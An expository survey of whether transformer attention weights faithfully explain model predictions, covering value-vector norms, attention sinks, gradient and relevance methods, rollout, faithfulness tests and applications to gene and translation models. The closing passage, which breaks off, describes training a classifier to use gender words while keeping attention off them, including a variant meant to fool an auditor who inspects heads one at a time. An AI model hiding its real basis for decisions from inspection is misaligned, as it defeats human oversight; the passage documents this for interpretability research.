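In a transformer, each attention operation is a head, and a layer usually runs several heads side by side. To update position $i$, a head takes the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ that it can read, transforms it, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as

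$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

$W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ transforms it into $f(x_j)$, the vector the head passes on after weighting it by $\alpha_{ij}$. An attention heatmap shows $\alpha_{ij}$ but not $f(x_j)$. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.08, while the second contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long even though the second token has a quarter of the weight.

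### Value vectors of different sizes

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-weighted attention, which measures the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. They applied it to BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that many of BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, which only marks where a passage ends, and that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The changes had little effect because the separator's large weights tended to fall on short vectors $f(x_j)$, so weight and length largely cancelled out. For the separator, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69.

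For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths within a head typically differed from their average by about 22 percent. The correction is therefore large for separators and punctuation, and fairly modest for most words. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights didn't show this difference.

Models that write text from left to right often put most of their attention weight on the first token, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 405B went to the beginning-of-sequence marker on a typical prompt. They also examined a head in Gemma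 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker. The apostrophe had the largest value vector and the marker the smallest, so the head changes very little when it attends to the marker.

In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value vector was usually shorter than a typical one from the same head in five Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models. The median ratio of their lengths was between 0.05 and 0.30. The example above, with lengths of 0.1 and 2, has a ratio of 0.05, at the low end of that range.

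A sink can contribute almost nothing to a head's output and still matter a great deal, because it reduces the weight on other tokens. If a sink holds 0.8 of the weight, deleting it makes softmax multiply every other weight by five. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how a model's prediction error jumps by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens drop out of its working memory, and how keeping just four of them prevents this. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma 7B when the beginning-of-sequence marker was missing. A heatmap that shades the first token is therefore a poor guide to where information came from, though it may correctly indicate that the head was mostly idle. Some newer models have a gate on each head's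 output, so a head can emit nothing without needing a sink.

Some sinks carry information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that form later in the text, at positions that depend on the input. Tokens that attend to the same sink pick up a shared tag, which is still detectable in deeper layers. Discarding all sinks as noise would miss these, so each sink's value vectors need to be checked.

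Norm-weighting also ignores direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), after multiplication by their weights. The output is (1, 1). Norm-weighting ranks the second token above the third, although the second pulls against the output and the third supports it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each contribution points along the head's output $o_i$:

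$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

These values add up to 1 and can be negative. In the example they are 1.5, −1 and 0.5.

Cunningham and Cirone tested the measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In every layer, they zeroed the value vectors of the tokens that a measure ranked highest, or lowest, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention performed worst, norm-weighting did better, and contribution weights performed best at every removal rate. They excluded sinks from the removals, so raw attention performed worst even without its best-known error. But the test probably favours contribution weights, because it deletes the same vectors that they measure.

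*KVCompose* (2025) used norm-weighting to choose which tokens a model could drop from its memory. Norm-weighting brought modest gains for some Qwen models but clearly reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B. All these measures describe what a token adds to one attention output, and later layers may amplify that addition or leave it unused.

### Weights without a sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the model's answer from one that counts against it. Serrano and Smith ran into this with sentences that argued against a verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, built a test around it. They take the token $x^*$ whose score $e^*$ is largest in absolute value, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

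$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{violation if } e^* \cdot \Delta C < 0$$

Raw attention scores are always positive, so a violation means the model became more confident after the most attended token was removed. In one example, a model judges a restaurant review negative even though it contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Raw attention can highlight both phrases but can't show that "good service" counted against that judgment.

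The table gives the percentage of violations, averaged over three ways of removing a token. The simpler models have a single attention layer, mostly on top of a recurrent or convolutional encoder. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about images, and the tokens removed are usually image regions.

| Scores | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5 | 46.8 |
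| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention rollout (explained below) | – | 43.4 |
| Attention times gradient, one layer | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |

In the transformers, attention weights carried some information about how much a token mattered but almost none about whether it supported or opposed the answer. Tokens ranked highly by raw attention mattered more than random ones, with a comprehensiveness of 0.136 against 0.028 for random scores. But the most attended token opposed the answer almost as often as a random one did.

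The correction that did best multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In a classifier with one attention layer, the raw score is $\sum_t \alpha_t c_t$. Its gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $c_t$, so the product $\alpha_t c_t$ is the amount position $t$ adds to the score. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the corresponding values of $c_t$ are 1 and −1, the method returns 0.9 and −0.1.

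Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the gradient's sign, but their own breakdown suggests that the sign is only half of the explanation. On Yelp reviews, the violation rate was 31 percent for raw attention and 2 percent for the full product of attention and gradient. Multiplying attention by the gradient's sign alone gave 16 percent, and multiplying it by the gradient's absolute value alone gave 15 percent. On AG News, the absolute value did better than the sign, with 7 percent violations against 18. The size of the gradient helps because it changes which token ranks first.

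A gradient measures only a local slope, so in a deep network it can mislead about the effect of removing a token entirely. Violations rose for almost every method as the researchers added layers to their simpler models. In the transformers, combining attention and gradients in one layer fixed much of the sign problem but found important tokens no better than raw attention did, with a comprehensiveness of 0.127. Combining them across all layers raised it to 0.318. The violation test is unreliable when words are redundant, as is any test that deletes a single token, and it counts even a tiny change in the wrong direction as a full violation.

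### Mixed positions and paths around attention

After a transformer's first layer, the vector at each position contains information from many words, as in a BiLSTM. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each internal vector in BERT. After the first layer, the input token at a position contributed a median of 30.6 percent of the vector there. The median fell to 14.4 percent after the sixth layer and 10.7 percent after the twelfth and last. After the last layer, a token from another position was the largest contributor at 30 percent of positions.

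Despite these numbers, the words usually remain recognisable. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would have been about 1.7 percent, and a simple linear map could match 93 percent of the final vectors to the right token in the same sentence. It is often reasonable to label a deep position with its word, but not to assume that a head reading that position mainly uses information about that word.

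Information can also bypass attention. Each transformer layer has a residual connection, which adds the attention output to the existing vector. If that vector has length 10 and a head adds one of length 0.4, even the token that contributes most to the head's output may have little effect on the result. An MLP then transforms each position separately and can strengthen, erase or reverse what attention added. Attention weights don't measure the effects of the residual connection or the MLP.

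Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace weights back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

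In a two-layer network with two positions, A and B, A might attend only to itself in the first layer, while B puts 0.8 of its weight on A and the rest on itself. In the second layer, A might then put 0.9 of its weight on B. Rollout accounts for the residual connection by halving every attention weight and giving the other half to the position itself. After the first layer, 0.6 of what B holds therefore comes from the word at B. In the second layer, A's weight on B falls to 0.45, so that word's share in A is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, compared with a raw attention weight of 0.9.

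Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". They compared each method's scores with the effect of blanking out one word at a time. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model they used for film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout's good result came from a small model and a task that depends on one or two words, so it is weak evidence that rollout would do well elsewhere.

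Rollout also assumes that the residual connection contributes half of every layer's output, whatever the lengths of the vectors. It ignores value vectors and MLPs, doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions, and gives the same map whichever answer one wants to explain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

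Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Sinks make this bias much worse, because rollout multiplies their large weights across layers even though those weights have little influence. Suppose every position gives the first token 0.8 of its weight in every layer. Rollout halves this to 0.4, and whatever reaches the first token stays there, because that token can attend only to itself. The share left for all other tokens after $L$ layers is $0.6^L$, which is under 1 percent after ten layers and less than one ten-millionth after 32.

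Relevance propagation is more thorough. It starts from the score of the answer, $f_c(x)$, and distributes it backwards through every operation, including MLPs and residual connections. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, state the rule that the relevance $R_j^{(\ell)}$ of the units $j$ in any layer $\ell$ must satisfy:

$$\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = f_c(x)$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output among its inputs as positive and negative scores that add up to the output. If a unit computes 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, for instance, its relevance of 2 can be split into 6 for the first input and −4 for the second. At an attention head, a variant named AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the attention weight and the value vector. The weight's half continues to the queries and keys, so a word can receive relevance for directing the head's attention elsewhere,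 even if the head copied nothing from it. Norm-weighting and rollout can't represent this influence.

Conservation alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. An unequal split between weight and value, such as 30 to 70, would also conserve the total but would credit different words. The rules also have to cover every operation in the network. In five vision transformers, Nishankar and colleagues used plain gradients for the operations that AttnLRP has no rules for. The relevance either fell to zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The resulting maps still highlighted the right object, so looking at them would not have revealed the failure.

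### Different weights with the same output

Even with complete knowledge of the value vectors, part of an attention pattern may have no effect at all. Brunner and colleagues proved this with linear algebra. Stack the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ of the $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$, and write the weights for one position as a row $a$. The head's output is $aT$. Since every row of $T$ has passed through a value vector with only $d_v$ dimensions, the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, however long the text. If $n > d_v$, there are nonzero rows $\tilde a$ with $\tilde a T = 0$, and they form a space of at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. For any of them,

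$$(a + \tilde a)\,T = aT$$

The new weights give the same head output, and so the same final answer. To be valid attention weights, they must also sum to 1, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must add up to 0. This adds one more equation, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 dimensions.

The weights must not become negative either, and this limits how far they can move. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small step in any permitted direction is always possible. The longest step along $\tilde a$ is

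$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\ \tilde a_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{|\tilde a_i|}$$

In the earlier example, where three positions contribute 1, 0.5 and 0 to a single score, the weights can change without altering their sum or the score only along the direction (1, −2, 1) or its reverse. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) can move as far as (0.5, 0, 0.5) or (0, 1, 0), so the middle token's weight can be anything from 0 to 1. If the weights start at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the middle token's weight can vary only between 0 and 0.03. The result therefore undermines heatmaps of heads that spread their weight over a long text much more than those of heads that put nearly all of it on one token.

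*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head produces its weights. A head computes them from a query and a set of keys, so with the keys fixed, the weights can vary in only as many independent ways as the query has dimensions. If a head's queries have no more dimensions than its values, most of Brunner and colleagues' alternative weights may be ones that no query could produce. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to attention weights that no trained model computes. The argument limits which alternatives could have occurred, but the actual weights may still contain a component that has no effect on the rest of the network.

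Brunner and colleagues' effective attention removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output, by projecting the weights away from all rows $\tilde a$ with $\tilde a T = 0$. In the example, both (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0) become (0.4, 0.2, 0), so two contradictory heatmaps become identical. The third token's weight becomes 0 because its contribution is 0. In BERT, the peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. The corrected weights no longer add up to 1 and can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that also removes this part but keeps the weights a probability distribution. Neither method shows how much the remaining weights affect the model's answer.

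### How the corrections compare on recent models

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ranked input tokens by several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the probability of the correct next word with the top-ranked tokens blanked out, then with only those tokens kept. A method's score is the probability retained in the second case minus that in the first, summarised over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better. The tasks were completing facts (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb).

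| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Raw attention, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Rollout did far worse than the raw weights it was meant to correct, and on Known 1000 it did worse than a random order. This is probably partly because weight accumulates on the first token. Averaged raw attention came close to the best method on SQuAD, where the answer is usually in one short span, but fell far behind on IMDb, where sentiment is spread over many words.

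Target propagation, which did best in the comparison, is Jantsch and colleagues' own method. It sends the direction that represents the correct word backwards through the network, following both the values that heads copy and the queries and keys that control which tokens they attend to. It approximates the network as locally linear, so it may miss effects that depend on several parts acting together. Blanking out tokens also produces unnatural inputs. As a partial check, the researchers used the method to score all 1,024 attention heads on a task about names, then compared the scores with the effect of overwriting each head in turn. The two top-20 lists shared 70 percent of their heads. This supports the method's scores for heads more directly than its scores for words.

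Their comparison doesn't include norm-weighting, attention times gradient or relevance propagation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined relevance propagation in 60 cases where language models had failed. Perturbing the tokens that relevance propagation ranked highest fixed all 60, while perturbing those ranked highest by plain gradients didn't fix some of them. AttnLRP and another variant with different rules performed about equally well, which suggests the choice of rule didn't matter much in these cases.

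*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of transformers trained on gene activity, found that relevance propagation was the most faithful method for every architecture, but that the best combination of rules differed between architectures. The researchers chose each combination using the same evaluation they used to compare the methods, which gave relevance propagation an advantage.

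The faithfulness tests are also open to doubt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that test results can depend simply on whether a method concentrates its scores on a few tokens or spreads them widely. Nishankar and colleagues compared 14 methods on 10 vision transformers and found that none of the earlier methods was reliable on all of them. Rollout is not defined for models that restrict attention to small windows of the image. Many of these models were so robust to masking that hiding an important region often left the prediction unchanged, and the usual masking-based faithfulness score was indistinguishable from noise.

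## What attention reveals about current transformers

A faithfulness test that hides words can give different results depending on how it hides them. Basu and Chakraborty built ICE to measure this effect and applied it to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### One heatmap, two tests

ICE averages the attention weights of all layers and heads, then keeps the 20 percent of tokens with the most attention. It hides the rest, measures how much of the text's contribution to the score remains, and repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attended tokens beat, so chance would give 50 percent. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of 55 percent or more as positive evidence of faithfulness.

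Deletion hides the other tokens by removing them, while infill replaces them with tokens from other texts, after filtering out ones that would give away an answer. In the film example, the 79 percent preserved under deletion beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent. Infill gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves 39 percent and has a win rate of 68 percent.

The table shows the average win rates for attention, in percent, first for deletion and then for infill. Each figure comes from 500 texts. SST-2 contains short film reviews and IMDB contains long ones. The task in AG News is to identify the topic of a news item, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

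| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
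| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |

The two tests disagree most for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention scores 86.4 percent under word deletion but 42.6 percent, worse than chance, under infill. Gradients score about 83 percent under both. For this model, the choice of test therefore determines whether attention ranks slightly above gradients or far below them. For Qwen on the same task, attention scores about 77 percent under both tests.

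With 55 percent as the passing line, attention passes both tests in 15 of the 28 cases, neither in 8, and only one in the other 5. Some of those five disagreements could be noise, since the published confidence intervals for such win rates extend two to six points either way and LFM2's two scores on AG News are only six points apart. The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is far too large to be noise.

Even when both tests agree, other choices can change the score. GPT-2's win rate on SST-2 ranged from 43 to 73 percent depending on the prompt's wording. On one set of 100 texts, deleting words gave a win rate of 60 percent, while replacing them with a placeholder for unknown words gave 13 percent. However, Basu and Chakraborty think such placeholders make this kind of model break down. Both main tests also measure only sufficiency, so the model may have relied on other words.

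In the e-SNLI dataset, people marked the words that justify each answer. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether heatmaps that overlapped more with these words had higher win rates. For attention, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.03 in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, with 351 to 462 texts per model. Samples of this size would probably have revealed a correlation of 0.14 or more. On this task, a heatmap that matches human judgment is therefore no more likely to be faithful than one that doesn't.

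### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over all heads can obscure the few informative ones among hundreds. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini had to find the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of that kicker's three field goals. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

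They therefore learn a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. If $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to a piece of text $s$ while the model writes its answer, the score of $s$ is

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

To find the coefficients, they hide about half of the tokens at random and record how likely the model is to still write the same answer. They then choose the coefficients so that the total score of the visible tokens predicts this probability. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 such ablations each, but scoring a new text requires none.

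On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, these scores predicted the effects of ablations about as well as a surrogate fitted separately to each text using many ablations. The plain average did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task at hand, so they seem to capture something stable about the heads. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages also made the models more accurate on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different passages.

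This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which words a model depends on. But the weights alone don't show which heads are reliable, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 64,000 runs of the model to find out. The test is also rather favorable to attention, because it hides a token by stopping every head from attending to it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes the same approach for regions of an image, with one learned coefficient for each of a model's 1,152 heads. Its training examples include only correct answers, so the coefficients may be less reliable for explaining mistakes.

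Combining attention with gradients does not remove the need to choose heads. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, summed attention over all heads and multiplied it by integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then removed sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's original output became unlikely; a lower score means a faster fall. Including attention made little difference. On arithmetic problems, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.204 with gradients alone and 0.223 with attention included. On questions about long texts, Llama 3 8B scored 0.474 and 0.470. Three methods that remove one sentence at a time and record the effect mostly did better, though two of them blank out sentences exactly as the test does.

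### Switching off the heads themselves

A head can attend to the right words without being the one that passes them on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built on 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who identified "retrieval heads" that copy information directly from a text. Switching those heads off made models fail to find facts in long texts, while switching off random other heads did not. This is the most favorable case for reading an attention pattern, because once an ablation has confirmed that a head copies what it attends to, its attention weights show where the copied information comes from, at least on the kind of task tested.

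*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares random heads with heads that respond to the content of an argument and heads that respond to its abstract form. The researchers set increasing numbers of the top-ranked heads to zero, up to half of the heads in the model. At each step, they compare the damage with that from zeroing five random selections of the same size, none of which includes a top-ranked head.

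Zeroing a head also changes the input to every later layer, which can change where later heads attend as well as what they copy. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to separate these effects. The researchers run the model once and record all its attention weights, then run it again with the head zeroed and the recorded weights imposed on the other heads. In that study, zeroing the head gave similar results with and without the recorded weights, so the damage didn't come mainly from later heads attending to different places.

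### Attention between genes

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, with genes as tokens. Biologists have taken a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this interpretation against experiments that turn down one gene and record which others change.

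In each of 280 experiments on one human cell line, experimenters turned down one gene and measured which other genes changed. Rankings of those other genes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. Geneformer's attention weights scored 0.704, and the simple correlation between each gene's activity and that of the turned-down gene scored 0.703. Each gene's variance, which doesn't depend on which gene was turned down, scored 0.881. Variable genes apparently tend to change whatever the experimenters do.

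To test whether attention added anything to such general facts about each gene, Kendiukhov combined a gene's variance, its average activity and how often it went undetected into one predictor, which scored 0.895. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. With almost 560,000 pairs of genes, the analysis would almost certainly have detected a change of 0.005. In retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation, 0.747 to 0.658, which would have looked like a success on its own, but adding attention to the combined predictor raised the score by only 0.0001, from 0.942.

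Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention weights matched a database of known regulatory pairs. Ablating the top 50 lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which could be chance, whereas ablating 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, which was statistically significant. The top 50 may have mattered so little because of where the score was measured, and not because these "regulatory" heads do nothing for the prediction. The starting value of 0.704 is the score of the attention weights in layer 13. If the later scores also come from that layer, no ablation further along in the network could have affected them. This would explain why ablating every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. It would also explain why random heads mattered more, since the best regulatory matches are mostly in late layers and random heads are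 spread over all of them.

The finding that attention adds nothing to the prediction doesn't depend on these ablations, but it has other limits. Kendiukhov ran the prediction tests on Geneformer and used scGPT mainly in tests against databases of known gene pairs. Kendiukhov also had no case with known regulation to show that the procedure could detect regulation.

The result is also more informative about cells than about faithfulness. If Geneformer never learned which genes regulate which, its attention weights could describe its computation perfectly and still be useless for finding regulation. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) supports this reading, since the features it extracted from both models' activations also reflect genes that are active together, with little sign of causal regulation. *Attribution-based diagnostics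 for single-cell foundation models* adds that, in recent benchmarks, such models didn't consistently beat simpler ones at predicting the effects of changing a gene.

### Pushing attention toward function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention inside working language models. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence, and whether more attention to them would help further. They added a constant $\delta$ to the relevance score of every such token $j$, in every head, before the softmax:

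$$\alpha'_j = \frac{e^{s_j + B_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + B_k}}, \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function word or punctuation mark}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At the highest setting, $\delta = 2$, the attention weight on each of these tokens grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to the others. A head that put 0.1 of its weight on them would put 0.45, while one that put 0.9 on them would put 0.985. Attention to these tokens, measured five tokens back and averaged over all heads, rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

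The models' behaviour hardly improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so they can't be sure that it also happened at the longer distances where they found no benefit. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds on GPT-2 and five on OPT-1.3B, but only two on each LLaMA model. Pushing every head by the same amount could also have helped some heads and disrupted others. The experiment is good evidence that raising average attention to function words doesn't reliably improve a model, but weaker evidence that no head's attention to them matters.

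Inserting commas at clause boundaries helped compared with inserting random content words. For a target word 80 tokens away in GPT-2, commas lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model another hidden state for collecting information, whereas the bias only redirects attention to existing ones. However, the random words also went in at random places, so the commas' position may explain part of the difference.

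Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at recalling facts. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. They conclude that the fall in attention does not predict recall, but their comparison between models suggests that it does. Between 5 and 80 tokens back, average attention fell by 92 percent in GPT-2, 90 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82 percent in OPT-1.3B. At 80 tokens, the models succeeded in 10, 58.5 and 84 percent of trials respectively, so the model that kept the most attention recalled the most. A comparison of three models of different sizes can't establish a link, but this one gives no evidence against it. The results within each of the two larger models support their conclusion better, because recall improved with distance while attention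 fell. However, increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

### Translation students guided by a teacher's attention

Attention maps look most useful in an experiment on translation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) gave a trained teacher model, Marian-MT, sentences with their translations. They used eight explanation methods to map how strongly each source word is linked to each word of the translation. They then trained new student models of the same design on 220,000 sentence pairs, feeding the maps into the attention of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They reasoned that a more faithful map should help a student more.

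The table shows BLEU scores, which rate from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference. In these runs, the student multiplied its own attention scores by the map.

| Translation into English from | No map | Integrated gradients map | Attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.8 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| French | 27.0 | 40.1 | 55.8 |
| Arabic | 40.7 | 54.2 | 66.4 |

Gains of 20 to 29 points are enormous, and at least part of them comes from information the maps carry about the reference translation. The teacher computes each map from the reference, and the student receives that map during the test as well as in training. Suppose the source is "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" and the reference is "I have read the book". The map has five columns, one for each English word, and the third points to "gelesen", so the student can learn the reference's length and which word translates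 "gelesen" before it writes anything. If the reference were "I read the book", which is equally correct, the map would have four columns. The map therefore helps the student choose the same version as the reference, which BLEU rewards.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the arrangement an oracle setting and suggesting that feeding the map to the encoder "makes future information accessible to the entire sequence". When they fed the maps into cross-attention instead, where the student draws on the source as it generates the translation, most maps made the translations worse. They attribute this to a fixed map no longer fitting once the student's wording departs from the reference, which again implies that the map is specific to one target sentence.

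Random control maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points and roughly diagonal ones by 3 to 4, so the real maps do contain something useful. But neither control contains any information about the reference, so neither can separate a helpful explanation from a leaked answer. In another version, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation, and attention maps computed from that same translation raised BLEU by 21 to 30 points. A fairer test would predict the maps from the source sentence alone, or compute them from a different correct translation.

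The comparison between methods still has some value despite the leak, because all eight had access to the same translation. Students made better use of the links between source and target words in Marian-MT's attention than of most gradient maps. That may reflect how easy the maps are to read rather than how faithful they are. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reconstruct each method's maps and found that the easier it was to recover the top three source words, the more the maps helped students. For the Marian-MT maps, the correlation across methods was between 0.88 and 0.97.

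Attention maps were less dependable with a different teacher, mBART. It put much of its attention on the last source token, as with the sinks described earlier. Adding its maps to the attention scores of the German students lowered BLEU by 1.1 points. Value zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' hidden states change, raised BLEU by 17.3 points with the same teacher and students.

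## Training attention to conceal, to repair and to select

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct answers, regardless of where its attention falls. Researchers have added terms to the loss, some to hide which words a model relies on and others to make attention a better guide to those words.

### Keeping attention off the decisive words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while attending to them as little as possible. In one task, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue, and declared words such as "she" and "Ms." impermissible. With $m_i = 1$ for impermissible words and 0 for the rest, they added this penalty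 to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

The sum is the attention mass, the total weight on impermissible words. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 when these words receive half the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1 percent. For BERT, which has many heads, the researchers penalised either the average over heads or, in case an auditor inspects heads one at a time, the head with the most weight on impermissible words.

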